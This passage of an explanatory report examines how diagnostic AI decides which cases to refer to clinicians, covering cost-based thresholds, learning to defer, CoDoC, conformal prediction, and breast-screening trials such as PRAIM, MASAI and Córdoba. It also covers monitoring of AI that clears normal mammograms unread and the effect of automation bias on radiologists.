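The right thresholds depend on how bad a referral is compared with an error. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for the simplest version of the problem. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and a referral a penalty of d. If the model's most likely answer has a probability p of being correct, issuing that answer carries an expected penalty of 1 − p. The system should therefore issue the answer only if 1 − p is no greater than d, which means that p must be at least 1 − d.

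*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of d = 0.2. For a yes-or-no question, the tool should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and refer everything in between. A top probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, so the rule can work with rough probabilities, provided they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

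In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of a referral can also vary from case to case, so a hospital could set a higher one at night, when few radiologists are on duty. But a referral has to cost less than an error, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes, or the system should always answer. With only two possible answers, it has to cost less than half as much as an error, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

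Chow assumed that the probabilities were correct. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed using several thresholds related to the different classes.

### When the clinician also makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns a penalty to referral but doesn't account for whether the clinician will get the case right. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detection tool that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the tool would refer these cases, but if the clinician is even worse at recognising them, the referrals make diagnosis less accurate.

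The remedy is to add the clinician's chance of error to the penalty for a referral. If her probability of being right about this kind of case is h, the penalty becomes d + (1 − h), and the system should refer only when h − p is greater than d. For example, if d is 0.05 and the tool is 85% likely to be right (p = 0.85), the tool should keep the case if the dermatologist is 88% likely to be right about such lesions, and refer it if she is 95% likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove the version without d in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. In that version, the system refers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

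Nobody knows h in advance, so developers estimate it from past cases. In *learning to defer*, the training data include the clinician's answer to each case as well as the correct one. Mozannar and Sontag add "refer" to the diagnoses that the classifier can choose from. Training rewards this option on cases that the clinician got right, so the classifier learns to refer the kinds of case that this clinician handles well.

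Training the two parts together also lets the diagnostic model concentrate on patients whom the clinician tends to misdiagnose, if it can't learn to diagnose everyone well. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, which used 2,000 everyday photographs for training and a simulated expert, joint training gave 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for estimating the model's and the expert's confidence separately. Simulated experts have been standard in this field, so it is unclear how well the method works with real doctors.

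### A screening example

By the same reasoning, the threshold for clearing a case unread may need to be low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed cancer counts 500 times as much as one reading by a radiologist, and that the radiologist finds 80% of the cancers in the mammograms she reads.

If a mammogram has a cancer probability of q, clearing it unread has an expected loss of 500q. Having a clinician read it has an expected loss of 1 + 100q, which is 1 for the reading plus 500 × 0.2 × q for the chance that the clinician misses a cancer. Clearing it has the lower expected loss only if 500q is less than 1 + 100q, so q must be below 1/400, or 0.25%.

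| Cancer probability | Cancers per 10,000 mammograms | Cost of clearing all unread | Cost of reading all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.25% | 25 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

The threshold is higher for a weaker reader because each reading achieves less. If she finds only half the cancers, the threshold becomes 0.4%. It also depends on the figure of 500, which is a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is. Halving that figure doubles the threshold.

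The example leaves out false recalls, in which a radiologist calls back a healthy woman for more tests. If the radiologist recalls 5% of healthy women, and each false recall is weighted the same as ten readings, the threshold rises from 0.25% to about 0.37%.

### CoDoC

A 2022 study, described in Ridley's *Radiologists and AI*, was an early large test of deferral. It used nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites and was led by Christian Leibig of Vara, the company that developed the software. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. When the AI cleared the mammograms most likely to be normal and radiologists read the rest, sensitivity was 89.8% and specificity was 94.4%. The software also assisted the radiologists with the cases they read, so these figures don't isolate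 the effect of deferral.

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial diagnostic tool, which rules out joint training. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC to work around this (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; final version in Nature Medicine, 2023). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic tool as it is and never uses the images. For each past case, it learns from the tool's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true outcome, for instance from a biopsy.

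CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the tool or the clinician does better at each score, and it refers cases at the scores where the clinician does better. The hospital chooses how much weight to give missed disease and false alarms in this comparison. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) gives an illustration in which the clinician does better at intermediate scores. The estimates are noisy when there are few past cases, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when data were scarce and made almost no difference when they were plentiful.

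The main test used historical mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. The baseline was double reading, in which two radiologists interpret the same examination, with a third opinion where needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
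| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with 66% less work for radiologists. The specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by closer to 20%. The setting that found more cancers also raised the false-positive rate from 3.9% to 4.9%. The researchers counted that as no worse than double reading because they allowed a difference of up to five percentage points, which is a wide margin for a programme where nearly everyone is healthy.

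The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, using five commercial AI tools. It improved specificity for three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but brought no gain for the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers trained the system on the test answers themselves, and it still barely improved on those two tools. If radiologists don't outperform the tool at any score, a rule that uses only the score can't identify cases worth referring.

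All these results came from tests on old cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as "purely theoretical". Google funded the work and employed most of the researchers. Trials in working breast-screening programmes came later.

### Methods since 2025

Researchers have since applied the same idea to other organs. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a 2025 system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, and dividing the scans between them cut the number radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

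The best cases to refer are sometimes outside the middle range. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, also from 2025, simulated four ways of sharing liver cancer screening. In the best one, radiologists checked the images in which the AI detected no lesion and those it classified as not needing a recall. This cut their workload by 54.5% without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity. In the German arrangement, by contrast, the AI alone handled the mammograms that looked most normal.

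A system can also refer only part of an image to a clinician. *DeferredSeg* (2026) applies deferral to individual pixels when software outlines a structure on a scan, so a clinician could redraw an unclear stretch of a tumour's edge and leave the rest alone.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) report what they believe is the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real radiologists' readings. Their main dataset has 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Unaided radiologists were 91.9% accurate, the AI alone 92.0%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. The classic method, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%. When the researchers added a third option, referring the case and showing the radiologist the AI's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38%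 of cases referred.

This is a large gain from a small dataset, and it needs replicating. The researchers pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into a single composite expert, so the system couldn't learn any one radiologist's weaknesses. The system also did equally well when its only input was the type of finding, such as an enlarged heart, which means it allocated whole types of finding without distinguishing between patients.

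### Conformal prediction sets

Another way to decide what to refer is *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of possible answers large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The borderline bone marrow cell described earlier illustrates this, with a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and 48% of being a precursor B-cell.

The laboratory first takes, say, 999 cells that were not used in training and whose types experts have established. For each cell, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct type, so a higher value means a worse prediction. It ranks the 999 values from lowest to highest and takes the 900th, because 900 is 90% of 1,000, the number of cells plus one. If this value is 0.6, the set for each new cell includes every type with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6, or 40%.

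The borderline cell gets a set containing both types, so the laboratory refers it to a pathologist. A cell with a 97% probability of being a plasma cell gets a set containing only one type, so the system can classify it. If no type reaches 40%, the set is empty and the cell should also go to the pathologist.

If new cells come from the same population as the 999, the sets will contain the correct type at least 90% of the time on average. The method's main attraction is that this holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated.

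But the 90% is an average over all cases. It doesn't mean that a particular patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the correct answer, and it may not hold for the cases that the system decides alone. For example, a system might give a single answer in 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and both answers in the other 300. A set with both answers always contains the correct one. If 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the correct answer, all 100 errors are among the 700 cases that no clinician reviews, so the error rate for those cases is about 14%.

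A tool can also meet an average guarantee while missing every cancer. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a tool that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.5% of the time, which satisfies a 99% guarantee. Developers can calibrate separately on women with cancer, so that the guarantee covers them as a group. For a 99% guarantee, they need at least 99 confirmed cancers. With fewer, the method can't rule out cancer for anyone, so every case has to go to a clinician.

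### Confident errors and new populations

Rules that refer only uncertain cases to a clinician miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in eight vision-language models, which take an image and a typed question and reply in text. They showed the models 3,888 brain MRI slices, asked whether each contained a tumour or gross abnormality, and had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

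The researchers tried every possible confidence threshold on the slices from patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. No threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers at 5% or less for any model, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right. When they allowed a 10% error rate, they could accept the best model's answers on 24% of the slices and each other model's answers on no more than 2.5%.

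One model, MedGemma-4B, had an average stated confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the lesions. Another, Gemma-4-12B, averaged 97% both when it correctly reported a tumour and when it wrongly reported one. Standard recalibration wouldn't solve this, because it changes the confidence values but not how the cases rank, and a threshold can only separate cases by rank.

The models were small by 2026 standards, and they received single slices, whereas a radiologist would have the whole scan. The study also tested the confidence that models state in words, which may be less informative than the internal scores that CoDoC uses. The results are a good reason not to use a chatbot's stated confidence to decide who sees a doctor, but they are weaker evidence against deferral in general.

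The other slices came from healthy volunteers. InternVL2.5-8B referred none of these to a clinician and was wrong on fewer than 5% of them, but it missed 58% of the lesions in the glioma patients. A hospital that tested it only on healthy people could have concluded that it was safe to use unsupervised.

Smaller shifts can also make a threshold wrong. In the screening example, suppose the tool gives each of 10,000 mammograms a 0.2% probability of cancer, just under the threshold. If that probability is accurate, clearing them costs 10,000 and reading them costs 12,000. If the tool is moved to a population where the true probability is 0.4%, clearing them costs 20,000 and reading them costs 14,000, but the system still clears them because the stated probability hasn't changed.

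Retraining the referral rule on local cases can help. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their mammography tool to a US screening centre that was not in its training data, its accuracy fell. After they retrained CoDoC, the referral rule, on cases from that centre, the combination of tool and radiologists outperformed either alone, with 55% fewer readings. But a hospital has to collect cases with known outcomes before it can rely on the rule, and again when its scanners or patients change.

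### Rare groups

A threshold that works well on average can work poorly for a group too small to affect the average. In the English mammograms, the AI alone had significantly lower specificity than the radiologists for women over 70. CoDoC referred more of these women, even though it had no information about age, and recovered much of the loss. It still did not outperform the radiologists for this group.

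Referral can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag found an example outside medicine, in software that flags offensive tweets. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated human moderator, but 45 points for a combined system that gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident. A hospital therefore can't assume that a fair-minded clinician will make the whole process fair, and it needs to measure errors in each group after cases have been divided between the software and the clinician.

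### Too many referrals

A cautious threshold sends more cases to clinicians, who may then have too little time for each. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* tested systems that identify patients' other illnesses from their medical records. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of ill patients found with the share of flagged patients who are ill. One algorithm had to refer 49% of patients to raise this score from 0.70 to 0.82, and another had to refer 54%.

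Suppose a radiologist has four hours to read the scans that a system refers to her from a list of 200. If the system refers 20% of them, she has six minutes for each. If it refers half, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and she can't make up time on the easiest scans because the system doesn't refer those. Her accuracy may then fall below the figure the developers used to set the threshold.

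Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing methods treat a clinician's accuracy as constant. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases it has referred and takes the reader's likely fatigue into account. It outperformed methods that ignore fatigue on four image datasets, but only one, a set of colon tissue slides, came from diagnostic medicine. The readers in these tests were simulated, and their accuracy rose briefly and then fell along a preset curve.

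Under FALCON's approach, late in a shift the AI may decide a hard case that it would have referred in the morning, so whether a doctor looks at a patient's scan could depend on the time of day. A hospital could avoid this by bringing in a second reader or leaving the case until the next day, which takes more money or time but keeps the decision with a clinician.

### Cases the clinician never sees

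In the model that Madras and colleagues describe, the human decision-maker passes on the system's answer whenever the system decides a case. The clinician has no authority over that case because she can't change or refuse a result she hasn't seen. For example, an endocrinologist who has a ten-year-old scan from another hospital can't use it to correct the system's result if she never sees the case.

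A clinician may still have authority over the rule that determines which cases she reads. Someone has to decide how many extra readings are justified to avoid missing one cancer, and clinicians could make that decision together. This would give them influence over thousands of diagnoses, but it differs from the authority to diagnose an individual patient. If the manufacturer sets the threshold, clinicians have neither kind of authority over the cases the system doesn't send them.

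Clinicians lose the most authority over the cases that a system clears. If the AI recalls a woman, she will see a clinician at her next appointment who can still conclude that nothing is wrong, but a woman it clears may not see anyone until her next screening or until she has symptoms.

According to Ridley, Leibig and colleagues wrote that their approach reduced work "without discarding the final oversight of the radiologists". Whether it does both depends on how radiologists handle the reports that the software generates for mammograms it classifies as normal. Radiologists save little time if they have to open the images before signing, but if they sign without looking, they take responsibility for a judgement they haven't made.

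Clinicians can keep more control by choosing which cases to refer to the AI. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* describes a scenario in which a radiologist reads every patient's images and marks each case as certain or uncertain, and the AI's reading settles the uncertain ones. But this saves her no reading time and gives the AI the final say on the hardest cases.

A hospital can also let clinicians reopen any case the system has cleared, and have them check a random sample of those cases. Reopening helps only if someone has a reason to look at the case. Random checks need a large sample because errors among cleared cases should be rare. If 10,000 cleared mammograms include ten cancers, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a radiologist who finds 80% of cancers might still miss it.

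## Breast screening: trials that divide the reading between AI and radiologists

Researchers have also tested dividing the reading between AI and radiologists in working breast-screening programmes in Germany, Sweden and Spain. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, even though around 97% are normal, according to Vara, the company whose software the German sites used.

The three main studies differ in how they handled mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study in which two radiologists still read each of these mammograms. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, one radiologist read each of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives MASAI's final results.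 The third study, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, used an AI method that left low-risk mammograms unread, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

| | PRAIM | MASAI | Córdoba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 461,818 | 105,915 | 31,301 |
| Comparison | Radiologists chose when to use the AI | Women randomised | Both methods applied to every woman |
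| Radiologists reading a low-risk mammogram | Two | One | None |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| Women recalled, with AI and without | 3.7% and 3.8% | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Reduction in reading | Not measured directly | 44% | 64% |

The table can't show which arrangement is best, because the programmes used different AI products and recall women at very different rates. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, pooled MASAI with two other studies, a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which AI assisted a single reader. The pooled detection rate was 13% higher with AI, but the plausible range was from 17% lower to 55% higher, and the reviewers advise against using the pooled figure.

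### PRAIM: the radiologist reads first

In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. PRAIM added Vara's software to this process at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites screened 463,094 women, and 119 radiologists took part.

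The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It initially showed nothing for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist then called one of these normal, an alert that the researchers call the "safety net" appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The alert limits automation bias because it appears after the radiologist has formed a view, whereas the "normal" tag is visible from the start.

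In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms were suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 of these, accepting it on 1,077 and rejecting it on 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts could account for most of the increase in detection. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. This is probably true of most of them, but every mammogram had a second reader, who might have caught some of the cancers.

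Nobody knows yet whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Each rejection may have spared a healthy woman a recall or missed a cancer. The researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

Radiologists could also overrule a "normal" tag. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had one. This helped the 20 women whose cancers were found, but the other 1,885 recalls were false alarms. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole.

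But the software may have tagged more than 20 cancers as normal in the AI group. It also scored the control group's mammograms, which radiologists reported without the AI viewer. The radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 control mammograms that the software classed as normal. At the same rate, the AI group would have had about 36.

The numbers are small, and the two groups differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the tag made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds reading tagged mammograms, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias. If so, the same bias could lead radiologists to miss cancers.

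### How far to trust PRAIM's comparison

Radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read all the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so more of the suspicious mammograms ended up in the control group. They switched for practical reasons. For example, the AI viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images together, and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software.

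The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis. They weighted the data to match the two groups on the AI's prediction and on which radiologists had read the mammograms, and the weighting made a large difference.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
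| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group. After adjustment, it had 2.5% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The control group's more suspicious mammograms should have raised its recall rate, so the reversal probably comes mostly from adjusting for differences between radiologists, some of whom recall more women than others.

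The adjustment may well be sound. The researchers chose the method after testing several on simulated data, and a dummy comparison with no real AI effect produced a difference close to zero. But the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on a statistical model they adopted after discovering the problem.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Some DCIS would never become invasive, so finding more of it may lead to unnecessary treatment. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and one of the lead authors, Stefan Bunk, is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer.

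### MASAI: one reader for most women

MASAI avoided the selection problem by randomising women to AI-supported or standard reading. The AI, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The 44% fall in readings implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader.

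The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. They are a better test than the number of cancers found because they include cancers that the screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers).

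Lund University's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the evidence. The 12% reduction in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and the result fell narrowly within their limit of 20% more interval cancers. A 20% increase would have meant about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women, so a programme has to decide whether to accept that risk in return for 44% less reading.

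Sensitivity gives a more favourable picture. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be chance, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, so finding them early may help. Some might never have caused harm, and finding these raises sensitivity just as much.

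*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the hopeful view of the additional cancers, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The interval cancers also looked less dangerous with AI. For example, 38 were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced, compared with 48 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, which makes them weaker evidence than the main comparison.

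In MASAI, one radiologist read each mammogram and could recall any woman, but a second radiologist read only the mammograms the AI scored 10. For most women, the AI therefore replaced the second radiologist, who might have seen a tumour the first overlooked. A commentary in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, published by Science Media Centre Spain, describes the AI as decision support and not a substitute for the radiologist, which is true of the first radiologist but, for most women, not of the second.

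A software update can therefore change how many radiologists read a woman's mammogram. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared this with version 2.1 on Norwegian data and found that the newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%, while the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, two readers would therefore see more of the cancers that radiologists can already find, but not more of those they tend to miss. The effect on workload would depend on how many healthy women also received a 10.

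Swedish regions are already adopting AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Lund University that starting is easy because it mostly involves connecting the software to existing IT systems. A region that does only this won't know, beyond the MASAI results, how the AI performs on its own machines or how a later version performs.

### Córdoba: low-risk mammograms go unread

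The Córdoba trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, also used Transpara 1.7 but removed both radiologists from low-risk cases. According to the registry entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI under the standard method. Under the AI method, no radiologist reads mammograms that score below 8, and two radiologists read the rest with AI help.

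ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, explains in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that each woman's mammogram went through both methods, so two radiologists still read the mammograms that the AI method left unread. The trial measured what would happen if radiologists stopped reading them, without yet making women depend on the AI alone.

It also let the researchers count missed cancers. If the AI cleared a mammogram and the standard readers found a cancer in it, the AI method had missed that cancer. A cancer that both methods missed would appear only later, as an interval cancer or at the next screen. Allegretto's report gives no figures for these later cancers, so a comparison of detection rates can't show how many both methods missed.

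The published detection rates also don't show how many cancers each method found that the other missed. The AI method found one more cancer per 1,000 women, or about 31 in total. That gain could have come from finding 36 cancers that the standard method missed and missing five that it found, or from finding 51 and missing 20. In the second case, 20 women would have received an all-clear despite having cancers that two radiologists would have found. A programme considering leaving some mammograms unread by radiologists needs to know the number of cancers missed as well as the overall gain.

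The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about seven more women in every 1,000 had to return for tests, for one more cancer found. Allegretto reports that the recall rate still met the trial's non-inferiority criterion. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%. Nobody can be recalled from an unread mammogram, so the additional recalls must have come from the third of mammograms that radiologists read with AI help.

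Results also differed by type of scan. With two-dimensional mammography, the AI method found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same, while radiologists' workload fell by 65.5%. A hospital that uses only tomosynthesis could therefore expect to reduce its radiologists' workload but has little reason to expect to find more cancers.

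According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues think that reporting a mammogram without a radiologist reading it requires more than the AI result. They also want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI. A radiologist who opens a mammogram can notice that it is blurred or that part of the breast is missing, so if nobody opens it, something else has to catch these problems.

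### Vara's certificate for unread reports

In September 2026, Vara announced that it had received a CE certificate, which medical devices need for sale in the EU. The certificate allows Vara's AI to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, but at least one radiologist must still read every other mammogram. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, notes that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women who have symptoms. An earlier certificate allowed the AI to act as one of the two readers.

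Vara says PRAIM provided an important part of the evidence. But Constantin points out that radiologists in PRAIM read every mammogram, so its main results come from a different arrangement. The closest evidence in PRAIM is a calculation Eisemann and colleagues made afterwards, in which they treated every mammogram the AI had tagged as normal as if no radiologist had read it. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls were 15% lower, and there were 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

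The calculation counts a cancer as lost only if radiologists found it in a mammogram tagged "normal". They saw the tag before reading these mammograms, and their median reading time was 16 seconds. If the tag made them miss cancers, the calculation makes reporting mammograms without a radiologist's reading look safer than it is.

Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON, a system that monitors the AI at each site. According to Vara, ATMON sets the site's operating point, which determines how readily the AI classifies a mammogram as normal, and then tracks changes in the mammography machines, the state of the software, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. The company says ATMON returns the whole site to full radiologist reading if these signals move outside set limits, and compares this to an autopilot that alerts the pilots when they need to take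 over.

Independent evidence suggests that sites need something like this. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 screening sites in the UK's National Health Service. They found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold, even though the AI had done well on 115,973 earlier mammograms from the same health service.

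ATMON itself is harder to judge because no independent assessment of it appears to have been published. No screening programme appears to have announced that it uses the unread mode. Vara says programmes won't adopt it "tomorrow" and that any rollout will follow national guidelines.

### What monitoring can detect

Some problems are much easier to detect than others. A hypothetical site, about the size of a typical PRAIM site, screens 2,000 women a month and usually finds 13 cancers. The AI clears 60% of mammograms. Two things then go wrong, at different times.

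First, a new machine produces slightly different images, and the AI starts clearing 65% of mammograms, or 1,300 a month, up from 1,200. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 45, so the monitoring system should detect the change within a month.

Later, the AI starts clearing one in ten of the cancers that the site would previously have found, while the share of mammograms it clears stays the same. The site now finds about 12 cancers a month, but nobody would notice the drop because chance often moves the monthly count by three or four. After a year, about 16 women with cancer would have received a normal result, and the fall in the site's yearly count would still be only slightly larger than ordinary variation.

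Pooling data from many sites would help if all the sites had the same fault, but not if the fault came from one site's machine. Interval cancers would eventually reveal some of the missed cases, but the MASAI researchers had to follow women for two years to count these cancers. A monitoring system can therefore react quickly to changes in the images or the AI's behaviour, but may take years to detect a rise in missed cancers.

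### What clinicians control when they supervise a system

When Vara's AI reports mammograms that no radiologist reads, radiologists supervise the site rather than individual cases. They could choose the operating point and the limits that trigger a return to human reading, or order that return themselves over a concern the monitoring system has missed. Vara's announcement says ATMON sets the operating point, but not who chooses the limits or whether a site's radiologists can change them. If the company controls both the operating point and the limits, radiologists may have little to do except resume reading when ATMON triggers it.

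The autopilot comparison is misleading here because a pilot who takes over can still change what happens to the passengers on board, whereas returning a site to full reading protects only women screened from then on. If a fault lasts a month at the imagined site, about 1,200 women or more will already have been cleared and received their results. Radiologists would have to go back and read those mammograms, and it is unclear from Vara's announcement whether ATMON requires this.

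Returning to full reading also takes staff. The imagined site needs 4,000 readings a month with double reading, but only 1,600 if the AI clears 60% of the mammograms and two radiologists read the rest. A programme that cut its staff to match would need two and a half times as many readings as soon as the monitoring system switched the AI off. It would then have to delay results, rush the reading or keep relying on an AI it has reason to distrust. The return to human reading is a real safeguard only if the programme keeps more radiologists available than it normally needs, which gives up part of the saving that made unread reporting attractive.

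## How seeing the AI's answer changes a clinician's judgement

A programme that keeps enough radiologists to take over from a failing AI can still get poor results if the AI's answers have changed how those radiologists judge scans. The same risk exists in everyday review, where a clinician's conclusion may depend on what the tool shows her, whether she sees it before or after forming her own view, how much time she has, and how much extra work it takes to disagree.

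Seeing the AI's answer can lead a clinician to make three kinds of error. An endocrinologist makes an error of *commission* if she orders a biopsy of a benign thyroid nodule because the AI wrongly flagged it. She makes an error of *omission* if the AI flags nothing and she overlooks a cancer she would have found alone. She makes an *unwarranted rejection* if she dismisses a flag that correctly identifies a cancer. Automation bias covers commission and omission. Efforts to reduce it can increase unwarranted rejection, because a clinician who has learned to distrust flags may distrust the correct ones too.

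### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on commission errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that guides follow-up. They saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI with each mammogram. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

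| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. This group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

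These percentages don't predict how often radiologists will make mistakes in a real clinic. The supposed AI first gave ten correct answers, which encouraged the radiologists to trust it, and was then wrong on 30% of the main set. A very experienced radiologist who scored 82.3% with correct suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones would be about 71% accurate overall with a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 80% accurate with one that is wrong 5% of the time. This assumes she would rely on both tools equally, but she might check the better one less.

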